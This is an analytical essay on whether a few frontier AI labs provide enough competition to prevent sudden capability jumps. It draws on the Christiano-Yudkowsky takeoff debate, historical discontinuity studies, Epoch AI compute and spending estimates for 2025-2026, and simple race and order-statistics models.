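# Whether a handful of frontier labs is enough competition to rule out large AI jumps

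## Why should competition prevent large jumps in AI?

AI has mostly improved in small steps, with an occasional large one. People who study AI's future disagree about which to expect next. If progress is gradual, researchers and governments can gain experience with each generation of systems before a slightly stronger one replaces it. A sudden advance would deny them that experience and could give one developer capabilities that nobody else has.

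One argument for expecting gradual progress in AI is based on competition. Economists call a market efficient when prices already reflect what traders know. An obviously underpriced share does not stay underpriced in such a market, because traders buy it and drive the price up. AI research may work similarly. If many well-funded groups are looking for improvements, one of them will already have found any gain that is both large and easy, so the remaining gains will be small or hard.

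A stock market has thousands of traders, but only a few organisations can pay for the largest training runs, because they use so much computing power, or compute. (A training run is the computation that produces one AI model.) These organisations are the frontier labs, which can train models at or near the highest capability yet. Whether so few competitors can prevent large jumps depends on how competition is supposed to prevent them, and the people who make the argument have had more than one mechanism in mind.

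### Jumps and leads

A *jump* is a sudden rise in the best available capability. Its size is how many months or years the same gain would have taken on the earlier trend. A *lead* is how long one developer has a capability that no rival has matched. *Smoothing* is the claimed tendency of competition to make progress arrive in small steps.

A lab can make a large jump and still have only a short lead. Suppose the record on some test of general ability is 100 points and has been rising by one point a month. A lab finds a new training method and releases a system that scores 124, a jump equal to 24 months of progress at the previous rate. Its rivals work out the method and match the score two months later.

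A small jump can also leave one company with a long lead. Suppose the record holder scores 100, while its nearest rival scores 94 and gains a point a month. The record holder then releases a system that scores 103, which is only three months of progress at that rate and surprises nobody. It is alone at that level for the nine months its rival needs to reach 103.

### How large is large?

Writers on the subject use very different thresholds for a large jump. For the labs, which release new models every few months, a jump worth half a year of progress at the usual rate is already a lot. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress and calls them "large" only at a hundred. In its example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year,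 and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years.

By that standard jumps are uncommon but real. The group examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found at least one of ten years or more in 20 of them. Ten events produced a clear break worth over a century. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy released per weight of explosive, and the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built. AI supplied no such case: the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped by more than ten years, and neither did accuracy in image recognition with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the boom in deep learning. (The image-recognition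 trend before AlexNet was only two years long, so it is a weak baseline.)

A threshold of ten years ahead of trend is sensible for bridges and ships but coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. An AI system four years ahead of trend would outclass every other system, yet it would not count as a large jump.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the arrival of powerful AI slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. A four-year doubling would mean growth of roughly 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" arrival would bring growth far faster than today's. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year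 doubling* (2020) found two apparent periods, both before 3000 BC, that would have failed Christiano's test if its intervals were lengthened to match the slower growth of the past. In the clearer case, output doubled within a thousand years, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand.

The economic test is a poor measure of jumps by AI labs. A lab could jump three years ahead of the capability trend without changing world output if regulators blocked the new system or customers were slow to adopt it. The number of months or years of trend progress a jump covers is a better measure of how competition affects research.

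### Three ways competition could smooth progress

Christiano made his case in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), where "takeoff" means AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since at least 2008 that takeoff would be sudden, went through the essay section by section and then debated Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records both. The essay starts from the idea that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already change the world almost as much. Competition is part of the reason to think that someone will build the slightly worse one and put it to use. It could make this more likely in three ways, which require different numbers of competitors.

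The most direct argument is that leading projects have already taken the easy gains. Yudkowsky described an AI system that only starts working once somebody tells its builders about a missing technique, such as batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a stable range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but denied that it happens at the state of the art ("sota"), "because the projects at sota have picked the low hanging fruit". A project that is behind can leap by adopting what others know, but the best project has nobody to borrow from.

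The argument could work with a single lab, provided it is rich and thorough. Such a lab would make easy improvements as it found them, with or without rivals, although rivals give it a reason to hurry. Extra searchers (groups that could find an important improvement first) help because they may try what the rich lab never thought of. Money is therefore enough for improvements that everyone in the field can already see, but the argument needs a variety of searchers for those that most people overlook, and having only a few labs starts to weaken it there.

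Historical trends give this mechanism some support. AI Impacts separated measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size, from measures of performance that come close to the product's purpose, such as a treatment's effectiveness. Jumps of at least a hundred years appeared in 11 of the 16 trends in product features but in none of the six trends in product performance. This fits the idea that people work hardest on the measures they care about, which leaves fewer sudden gains to find. However, six trends is a small sample, and the researchers picked them by hand.

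Competition could also smooth progress by bringing weaker versions to market early. Christiano argues in his essay that if a project can raise X dollars to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would only transform the world, and earn enormous profits for those six months. By the time the stronger system arrives, the world has been living with the weaker one. He makes the same point about military uses, where a smaller sum spent earlier would already have bought a considerable advantage.

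One investor is enough for the argument to hold, if it has the money to build the weaker system, knows the system would work and is free to sell it. That investor may be the same lab that later builds the stronger system. A second lab close behind strengthens the argument, because the first lab then risks losing sales by waiting. Without a close rival, a lab might improve its system step by step in private and release only the final version. Christiano himself expected usefulness to rise smoothly "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

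Christiano allowed that a newcomer with a faster rate of progress can gain a large advantage. This would produce a jump if people adopted the new approach only after it had become far better than the old one, but not if they switched while it was still slightly worse. He thought the early switch more likely. He would, however, expect a sudden takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day began to, because the accumulated gains would arrive together.

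Yudkowsky objects that the weaker version may be worth nothing. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite comparison is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes some average number of further splittings. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.001, the reaction grows. After ten thousand rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about one part in 22,000 of its starting size and the second has grown by a factor of about 22,000, even though their designs are nearly identical. If AI that improves AI has a threshold of this kind, spending half the money six months earlier earns no profit, and investors have no reason to do it, however many of them there are. Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison, since an AI has no equivalent to the loss of neutrons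 that makes a weak reaction fizzle, and any system that can steadily improve itself is in a sense already above the threshold. This disagreement is about how the technology works, so adding competitors would not settle it.

The last mechanism is copying. A follower, meaning a group that reaches a capability after another has shown it to be possible, can skip most of the search, so the discoverer doesn't stay ahead for long. Christiano assumes this more than he argues for it. His main evidence in 2021 was a guess that the chipmaker Nvidia's advantage would not last, because Google had caught up quickly. One capable follower is enough to end a lead, so this mechanism needs very few competitors. But copying a discovery doesn't make the original jump smaller. In the example of the 24-month jump, rivals caught up within eight weeks and the jump was still 24 months. At most, fast copying makes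 progress smoother by keeping one lab from accumulating several unshared discoveries and releasing them together.

### The dispute over AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, surprising many experts. Yudkowsky regards this as a clear case of AI progress jumping above its trend. Christiano questioned how big the jump was and gave a reason not to expect another like it.

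The numbers come from a follow-up conversation a few days later between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI. Go programs gained about one "stone", a fixed step in playing strength, per year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 the best of them played at the level of a strong amateur. The early AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger, which was on trend. One of those stones came from using more compute during play. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero (called AlphaZero in the conversation), was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 system. Elo is a rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, so AlphaGo Zero arrived about 11 years early.

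Christiano first estimated that the Go programs were five years ahead of the nearest competition. After working through the ratings, and deducting for extra hardware and for the way self-play inflates scores, he raised this to between seven and nine years, and then to "probably 10 years ahead", which he conceded was a lot more than five. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because it made the history look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Still, AI Impacts starts counting jumps at ten years, and Christiano, who was the gradualist in the debate, reached that figure himself. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists AlphaZero as a claimed jump that the group had not investigated. It adds that a confirmed jump, on a measure that people had already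 worked on, would make the group expect more jumps around the arrival of human-level AI.

Christiano explains the jump in Go by saying that hardly anyone had been trying. For decades the best Go programs came from lone programmers and small teams, and then a large lab with far more staff and compute took up the problem. One should expect a jump of a few years' progress when that happens, but it is hard to repeat, because once large labs are working on a problem, no much larger kind of organization is left to enter. He put research spending in 2021 at around $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and expected something more like trillions by the time AI became powerful enough to matter most. When Yudkowsky remarked that it is hard to get ahead of the chip manufacturer TSMC, Christiano agreed that with hundreds of billions invested "it is hard to pull ahead (though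 could still happen)". But he said his expectations would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

This position is stronger than an appeal to smooth curves alone because it predicts where jumps will happen. They should appear in neglected fields and become rarer as a field attracts money. Christiano described this as a shift from "innovation" to "industry". A new idea starts small, when few people care about it, and by the time it matters a great deal, many people are improving it. He thought deep learning was already well into this shift, with fewer surprises each year and more of the gains coming from predictable increases in scale. Even the atomic bomb, the hardest case for his view, was built by a country responsible for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, rather than by a small outsider.

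Yudkowsky replies that money spent on a field is the wrong thing to measure. In 2016 companies were spending billions on better software, but this made no difference to Go, because no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was building a system like AlphaGo. He wrote that advances very often come where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of world spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor was a tiny part of world spending on weapons. On this view, Christiano has to assume that AI research contains no secrets in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of things that someone could find out but few people yet believe. He has to assume that nobody could put $1 billion into the decisive approach before anyone else had put in $100 million. *Takeoff Speeds* does not show that AI research will look like this,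 and Yudkowsky thinks most technologies have not.

Yudkowsky also argues that financial markets react late, even though they have far more participants than AI research and much lower barriers to entry. He had been reading about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande for weeks before share prices fell sharply, and he thought markets had also been late to react to Covid and the American mortgage crisis. Christiano replied that the market as a whole had dropped by only 1.5 percent, after falling 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that moves of this size are close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The exchange proves little about prices, but if thousands of traders can all overlook something, a few labs can too.

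In the most extreme version of the sudden view, the number of frontier labs would not matter. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on the debate, describes a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. The competitors would then include anyone with a good idea and a modest number of chips. But Yudkowsky told Christiano that the decisive path might instead be one that many people are already pursuing, with "dozens of competing chasers", though this sounded to him less like the history of technology he knew.

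Christiano is not certain of the gradual view either. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Elsewhere he has put the chance that the world fails his doubling test at about 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky expects at 10 to 20 percent. So even the best-known defender of smooth progress sees a substantial chance that competition will not prevent a large jump.

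Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about different quantities. Christiano counts money and effort, and expects a field with enough of both to behave like an industry. Yudkowsky counts how many groups are working on the same approach at the same time. The two measures lead to the same conclusion when a lot of money is spread over many groups, which is roughly what both men had in mind when they imagined a mature AI industry. They lead to different conclusions when the same money is concentrated in a few groups. If a trillion dollars is divided among four labs instead of a hundred, the total investment is the same, but many more approaches may be pursued by only one lab or by none. Neither man said how many groups would be enough.

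## How many organisations can afford to train a leading model?

Two companies had the best general-purpose AI models in late 2026. At least five had enough compute to stay close to them, and several dozen had trained a large model. All of these groups matter to the argument from competition, because finding an improvement first costs far more than repeating it. An organisation that can't afford to search for improvements may still be able to repeat the ones others find.

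### Counting the competitors

The narrowest count includes only the developers of the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute, costs and abilities of AI systems, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the two highest scores in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google DeepMind is the usual candidate for third place. In May 2026 it looked weaker than the other two at agentic coding, in which a model writes software largely on its own, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described it as "definitely not out of the race".

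A wider count includes every developer with at least a tenth of the leader's compute. A lab of that size can still test new ideas, though fewer and on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the best public estimates of compute, covering five developers at the end of 2025. The figures are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, and include compute for serving customers as well as for research and training.

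| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A tenth of OpenAI's compute is about 174,000 H100-equivalents, and even SpaceXAI has more than three times that. Microsoft and Amazon may also qualify, but Epoch AI knows little about the size of their in-house efforts. The estimates leave out large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The number of organisations that meet this threshold is therefore at least five and could be closer to ten.

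Smaller Chinese developers spend far less on compute than OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses figures from the share prospectuses of Z.ai and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over twelve months in 2024 and 2025, Z.ai spent $216 million on compute for research and development, and MiniMax spent $141 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

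The widest count includes every developer that has trained a large model. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) in training, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Most developers release several models, but even if each had released five to ten of these, there would be 30 to 65 developers. Many are far behind the leaders. The largest training runs by then were a thousand times bigger than the 10²³ threshold, and the best models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by some months.

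The leading group can change within a few years. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and now also rents computing capacity to rivals, including Google. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. But the company also plans to enlarge its second site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it has not quite left the leading group.

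Meta has long owned many AI chips, but it uses a large share of them to choose the posts and advertisements shown on Instagram and its other services. Late in 2025 the company turned sharply toward frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

### What a competitor has to pay for

People often describe the price of entry as the cost of one big training run. Denain and Wu estimate that cost by dividing the number of operations in the run by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. A chip of the type they assume could in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second, but it achieves only 15 to 35 percent of this in the main stage of training. Renting one costs between $1.50 and $3 an hour. With these figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million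 and $560 million, which hundreds of companies could afford.

But before the final training run, a lab also uses compute to test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic training data, repeat failed jobs and train models that it never releases. Final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Denain and Wu found that the share was also small at the two Chinese companies, at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax.

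If nine-tenths of the money goes on finding out what works, followers, which learn the answer from other companies, might get a similar model for a fraction of the price. They should then spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than companies that do the research themselves. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai hardly does, and much of MiniMax's final-run spending went on a family of video models. Without those runs, its share falls to about 12 percent, although this understates the true figure because the total still includes the research behind the video models. Three companies are too few to settle how much followers save.

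The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

Anthropic published the newest costs in the prospectus for its planned share sale, which it made public on October 26, 2026, and in the third-quarter results it added a week later. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a cost of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. The cost for all of 2023 was $433 million.

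These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate spending on the search for better models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. If Anthropic did the same in 2026, it was spending roughly $5 billion on research compute every three months, as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2024.

Staff are the other large expense, though companies rarely report staff spending in a way that allows comparison. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to an earlier confidential draft reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The remaining $5.3 billion covered staff and all other operating expenses. Epoch AI, which breaks down the spending of several AI companies, could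 not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest.

The cost of staying at the frontier has also been rising faster than before. In an older estimate, the cost of training a leading model grew 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic's total spending on compute now grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before.

### How much of the world's compute do the leaders use?

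The large labs do not yet use most of the world's AI chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic over 1 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five richest developers together probably had less than half of the total.

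The later estimates in the table also support this, but only narrowly. Their medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 percent of 16 million but just over half of 12 million. The other chips are used to recommend videos and products, generate images, run downloadable models, and run workloads for smaller developers and cloud customers.

The leaders' share of the world's compute may grow quickly. Epoch AI gives an example in which two firms together start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching about 36 percent after two years and 84 percent after five.

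In this example, the rest of the world's compute also grows. Suppose there are 100 units of compute at the start, 20 with the two firms and 80 elsewhere. Five years later there are 24,300 units, of which the two firms have 20,480 and everybody else has 3,820. Everybody else's compute has grown about 48-fold, but it has fallen from four times the two firms' total to less than a fifth of it. Far more organisations could then train a model the size of today's largest, but hardly any could train one close in size to the largest models of that time.

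In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from about 10 by 2026 to around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Far fewer models use over a tenth of the largest run's compute. The historical median is three a year, and the forecast's middle scenario had eleven in 2030. Its extreme scenarios ranged from three to 56, so Epoch AI was very unsure how many models would come that close to the largest run. These are also counts of models, and one company can train several in a year.

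The example's growth rates are plausible. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and the world total tripled in 2025. But the two firms could outgrow the total for only about five and a half years, because by then they would have all of it. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading labs could no longer increase their share of the world's compute and still wanted to quadruple their own every year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres annually. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

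### What narrows the field and what widens it

Large fixed costs favour companies that already have customers. An experiment costs the same whether the resulting model has a thousand users or a billion, so a lab with more revenue can spread that cost over more income. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

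Chips are scarce as well as expensive. The hourly price of renting them rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, and told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the purchase was one of two main reasons Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. A newcomer without long contracts would have to pay the higher price for all its compute.

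Long contracts also reserve capacity before a newcomer can bid for it. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Almazora, when the reported total was still $518 billion, Anthropic had to pay about 80 percent of it whether or not it used the compute.

Even a lab as rich as Anthropic depends on competitors for compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with compute, own stakes in it and sell competing AI products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic is now arranging its own dedicated data centres, partly to reduce this dependence.

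Revenue is probably the strongest force for concentration at present, because a lab with a good model earns the money to build the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms combined earn about a tenth as much from AI as the two American companies.

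Competition can weaken this cycle because rivals who force prices down leave each other with less money for research. Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was small compared with its total revenue of $17 billion.

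Cheaper hardware is the steadiest of the forces that increase the number of competitors. A dollar has bought about 30 percent more AI computing power each year. At that rate, the cost of a training run of fixed size halves in a little over two and a half years. This helps followers repeat what the leaders did some time ago, but it does not help anyone keep up with leaders whose spending triples or quadruples every year.

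Users outside the top five also have plenty of compute. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, nearly 10 million of them belonged to these other users. Epoch AI points out that a lab with only one million could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023). But most of these chips are already in use, and a new lab would have to outbid their current users.

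Rich technology companies that already own the chips would find it easiest to enter. At the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or about five million H100-equivalents, counting chips not yet installed. Its lab DeepMind probably used less than half of that. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Such a company can become a much stronger competitor by moving chips between divisions, without waiting for new ones to be made. But even these companies have limited funds. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year.

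Outside money can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the leading labs' growth. Anthropic already has one of the best models, so its case is weaker evidence that lenders would also finance an unproven rival.

Governments could also pay for a frontier lab, but they might not be able to get enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This comparison covers only one site, not all of China's compute, but a state that relies on domestic chips may still have trouble matching even a single American company.

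Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that fewer organisations can afford to train a leading model, because the top labs' revenue and reserved computing capacity are growing faster than hardware is getting cheaper. Below that level, the number of organisations that can afford to train a model of a given size grows each year.

### Why measures of concentration disagree

Economists often measure how concentrated an industry is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal-sized firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

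The index is about 2,220 for the compute of the five developers in the table, the same as for four and a half firms of equal size. If the market is instead all the AI compute running in the world, the five have shares of between 4 and 11 percent. The index is then only about 325, assuming everyone else is small, which corresponds to some 31 equal firms. If the five are grouped by the nationality of their parent companies, the index is 10,000 and there appears to be a single competitor, because all are American. The three results use the same estimates and differ only in what counts as the market and what counts as one firm.

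An index based on model releases usually makes the industry look open, because it gives a small developer's modest model the same weight as one that cost a thousand times more. A company can also raise its share by releasing the same system in several sizes. Epoch AI recorded about 70 notable new models in 2023, but historically only about three a year have come within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

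Counting users makes the industry look more concentrated, because a few popular products attract most people. OpenAI has around a billion users. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, and in 2025 two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue. It therefore has far fewer users than OpenAI, but its revenue had nearly caught up by 2026. User counts also miss much of the use of open-weight models, because people can run them on their own machines without telling the developer.

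Country-level measures can show whether the United States is ahead of China, but they group OpenAI and Anthropic together as if they were one laboratory with one research plan. They therefore leave out the competition between labs that is supposed to prevent jumps.

The most useful index for that argument would use research compute, because labs use it to run the experiments that lead to improvements. Companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute, so nobody can yet calculate such an index reliably. A lab that serves fewer customers could have more compute left for experiments than a larger rival, so the ranking in the table may not reflect which labs are most likely to make the next discovery.

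## How does the number of competitors change the size of a jump?

Extra competitors make a discovery come sooner and shorten the discoverer's lead, but they don't make the discovery smaller. Whether more competition makes progress smoother depends largely on what there is to discover.

In a comment on Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 dialogue, a reader proposed a simple model in which the smoothness of AI progress depends on the lumpiness of the available discoveries (how much progress comes from a few large discoveries rather than many small ones) and the total effort people put into the search. For a given lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother, so AI would advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people. But if discoveries are lumpy enough, progress could be jumpy even after investors had spent tens of trillions of dollars. The reader expected progress to be smoother than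 this in practice, because even a unique insight usually needs many small problems solved before it works well.

Another reader thought that more people would clearly make progress faster, but doubted that they would make it more continuous. Perhaps the causation runs the other way. A field with many small, valuable improvements to be made attracts a crowd because researchers don't have to be exceptional to contribute, while a field with a few large improvements attracts only the few people who can make them. The number of people working on AI would then reflect the kind of progress available today, and would be only weak evidence against a large jump later.

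Christiano replied that fields with a lot of spending have mostly progressed gradually, and he saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. But both readers' accounts predict that crowded fields progress gradually, so this record can't show which account is right. A better test would be a field that became crowded for some unrelated reason, such as a government lifting a ban on research.

Using the model also requires deciding who counts as part of the field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After almost any jump, someone can define the field so narrowly that almost nobody was in it. Progress also looks smoother in a broad field, because the jumps in its parts average out. For AI labs, the safest choice is to count the groups working on the same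 approach, since they are the ones who could have made the discovery first.

### A race to one discovery

Suppose N labs are looking for the same improvement. Each has a constant chance of finding it in any month, and a lab working alone would need 24 months on average. The first discovery then comes after an average of 24/N months. The other N − 1 labs still have the same monthly chance as before, so the next discovery takes another 24/(N − 1) months on average, which is the winner's expected lead.

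Rivals can also copy the winner's method. Suppose copying alone would take each rival six months on average. Each rival could still find the improvement independently, so its monthly rate of success rises from 1/24 to 1/24 + 1/6, or 5/24, and its average wait falls from 24 months to 4.8. The expected lead falls to 4.8/(N − 1) months.

| Labs | Months to first discovery | Lead without copying (months) | Chance of a lead over a year, without copying | Lead with copying (months) |
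|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 61% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6 | 14% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 21 | 1.1 | 1.2 | under 0.01% | 0.2 |

Five labs that copy well have the same expected lead as 21 labs that don't copy. Actual leads vary a lot by chance, though. With five labs and no copying, the winner stays ahead for more than a year in about one race out of seven.

The jump is the same size whether there are two labs or 21. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, explained why using a hypothetical algorithm that could reason about science as well as a person without much compute. Whether such an algorithm exists, he said, is "just a fact about the physical world". More researchers could find it sooner without making it less powerful. In the race above, going from two labs to 21 shortens the wait for the jump from a year to about five weeks,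 so everyone outside the labs has less time to prepare.

The race model makes the simplifying assumption that the labs' chances of success are constant and independent of each other. If all of them are waiting for the same new chip or the same published result, they may succeed within weeks of each other, and the lead will be shorter than the formula predicts. If the discovery takes more compute than the rivals have, the lead will be longer.

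### Firms and projects

Adding a lab to the race also adds effort, so the table combines the effects of having more labs and doing more work. Holding total effort fixed separates the two. Suppose there are 100 research projects, each of which would take 600 months on average to find the improvement alone. Together they find it in six months on average, however they are divided among labs.

Who owns the projects affects only the length of the winner's lead. If 100 firms run one project each, the winner stays ahead for slightly over six months on average. If four labs run 25 projects each, the average lead is eight months, because only the 75 projects at other labs can end it. With two labs running 50 projects each, it is 12 months. Going from two labs to four shortens the lead by four months, and going from four to 100 shortens it by only about two more.

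In this example, Christiano's measure, the amount of money, works better than Yudkowsky's, the number of groups. Once there are a few labs, splitting the same work among many more hardly changes the size of a jump. But the example treats the projects inside a lab as independent, even though they share managers, software and a compute budget. A research director who thinks an idea is hopeless can keep all 25 of the lab's projects away from it. If each lab effectively makes one bet, four labs make four bets, however many people they employ. Labs that share the same assumptions may make even fewer separate bets.

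### The gap between the best two results

In the race, every lab eventually finds the same thing, but real labs try different ideas and get results of different quality. Suppose each lab's result is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The expected gap between the best and second-best results then depends on the shape of the distribution, especially on how common very good results are.

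In the simplest case, each competitor's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between a worst and a best possible value. The N results divide this range into N + 1 pieces of equal average length. One piece lies between the best two results, so the expected gap between them is 1/(N + 1) of the range. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, very good results are possible but rare, and the gap shrinks slowly as N grows.

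In an exponential distribution, the average gap between the best result and the runner-up doesn't shrink as competitors are added, because it is the same however good the runner-up is. A power law has even more extreme results. In the version shown here, the chance of a result at least x times the smallest possible one is 1/x².

| Labs | Even spread (fraction of range) | Normal (standard deviations) | Exponential (multiples of the average result) | Power law (multiples of the smallest result) |
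|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1 | 8.9 |

With this power law, the gap between the best two labs grows as more labs join, because a larger group is more likely to include an extraordinary result. But the expected ratio between them stays the same, with the best on average twice as good as the second best whether there are two labs or 100.

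The same numbers apply to attempts made one after another. When a new attempt sets a record, the old record becomes the second-best result, so the improvement is exactly the gap in the table. If results are exponentially distributed, the thousandth attempt has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting a record, but when it does, the average improvement is the same as for a record-setting tenth attempt.

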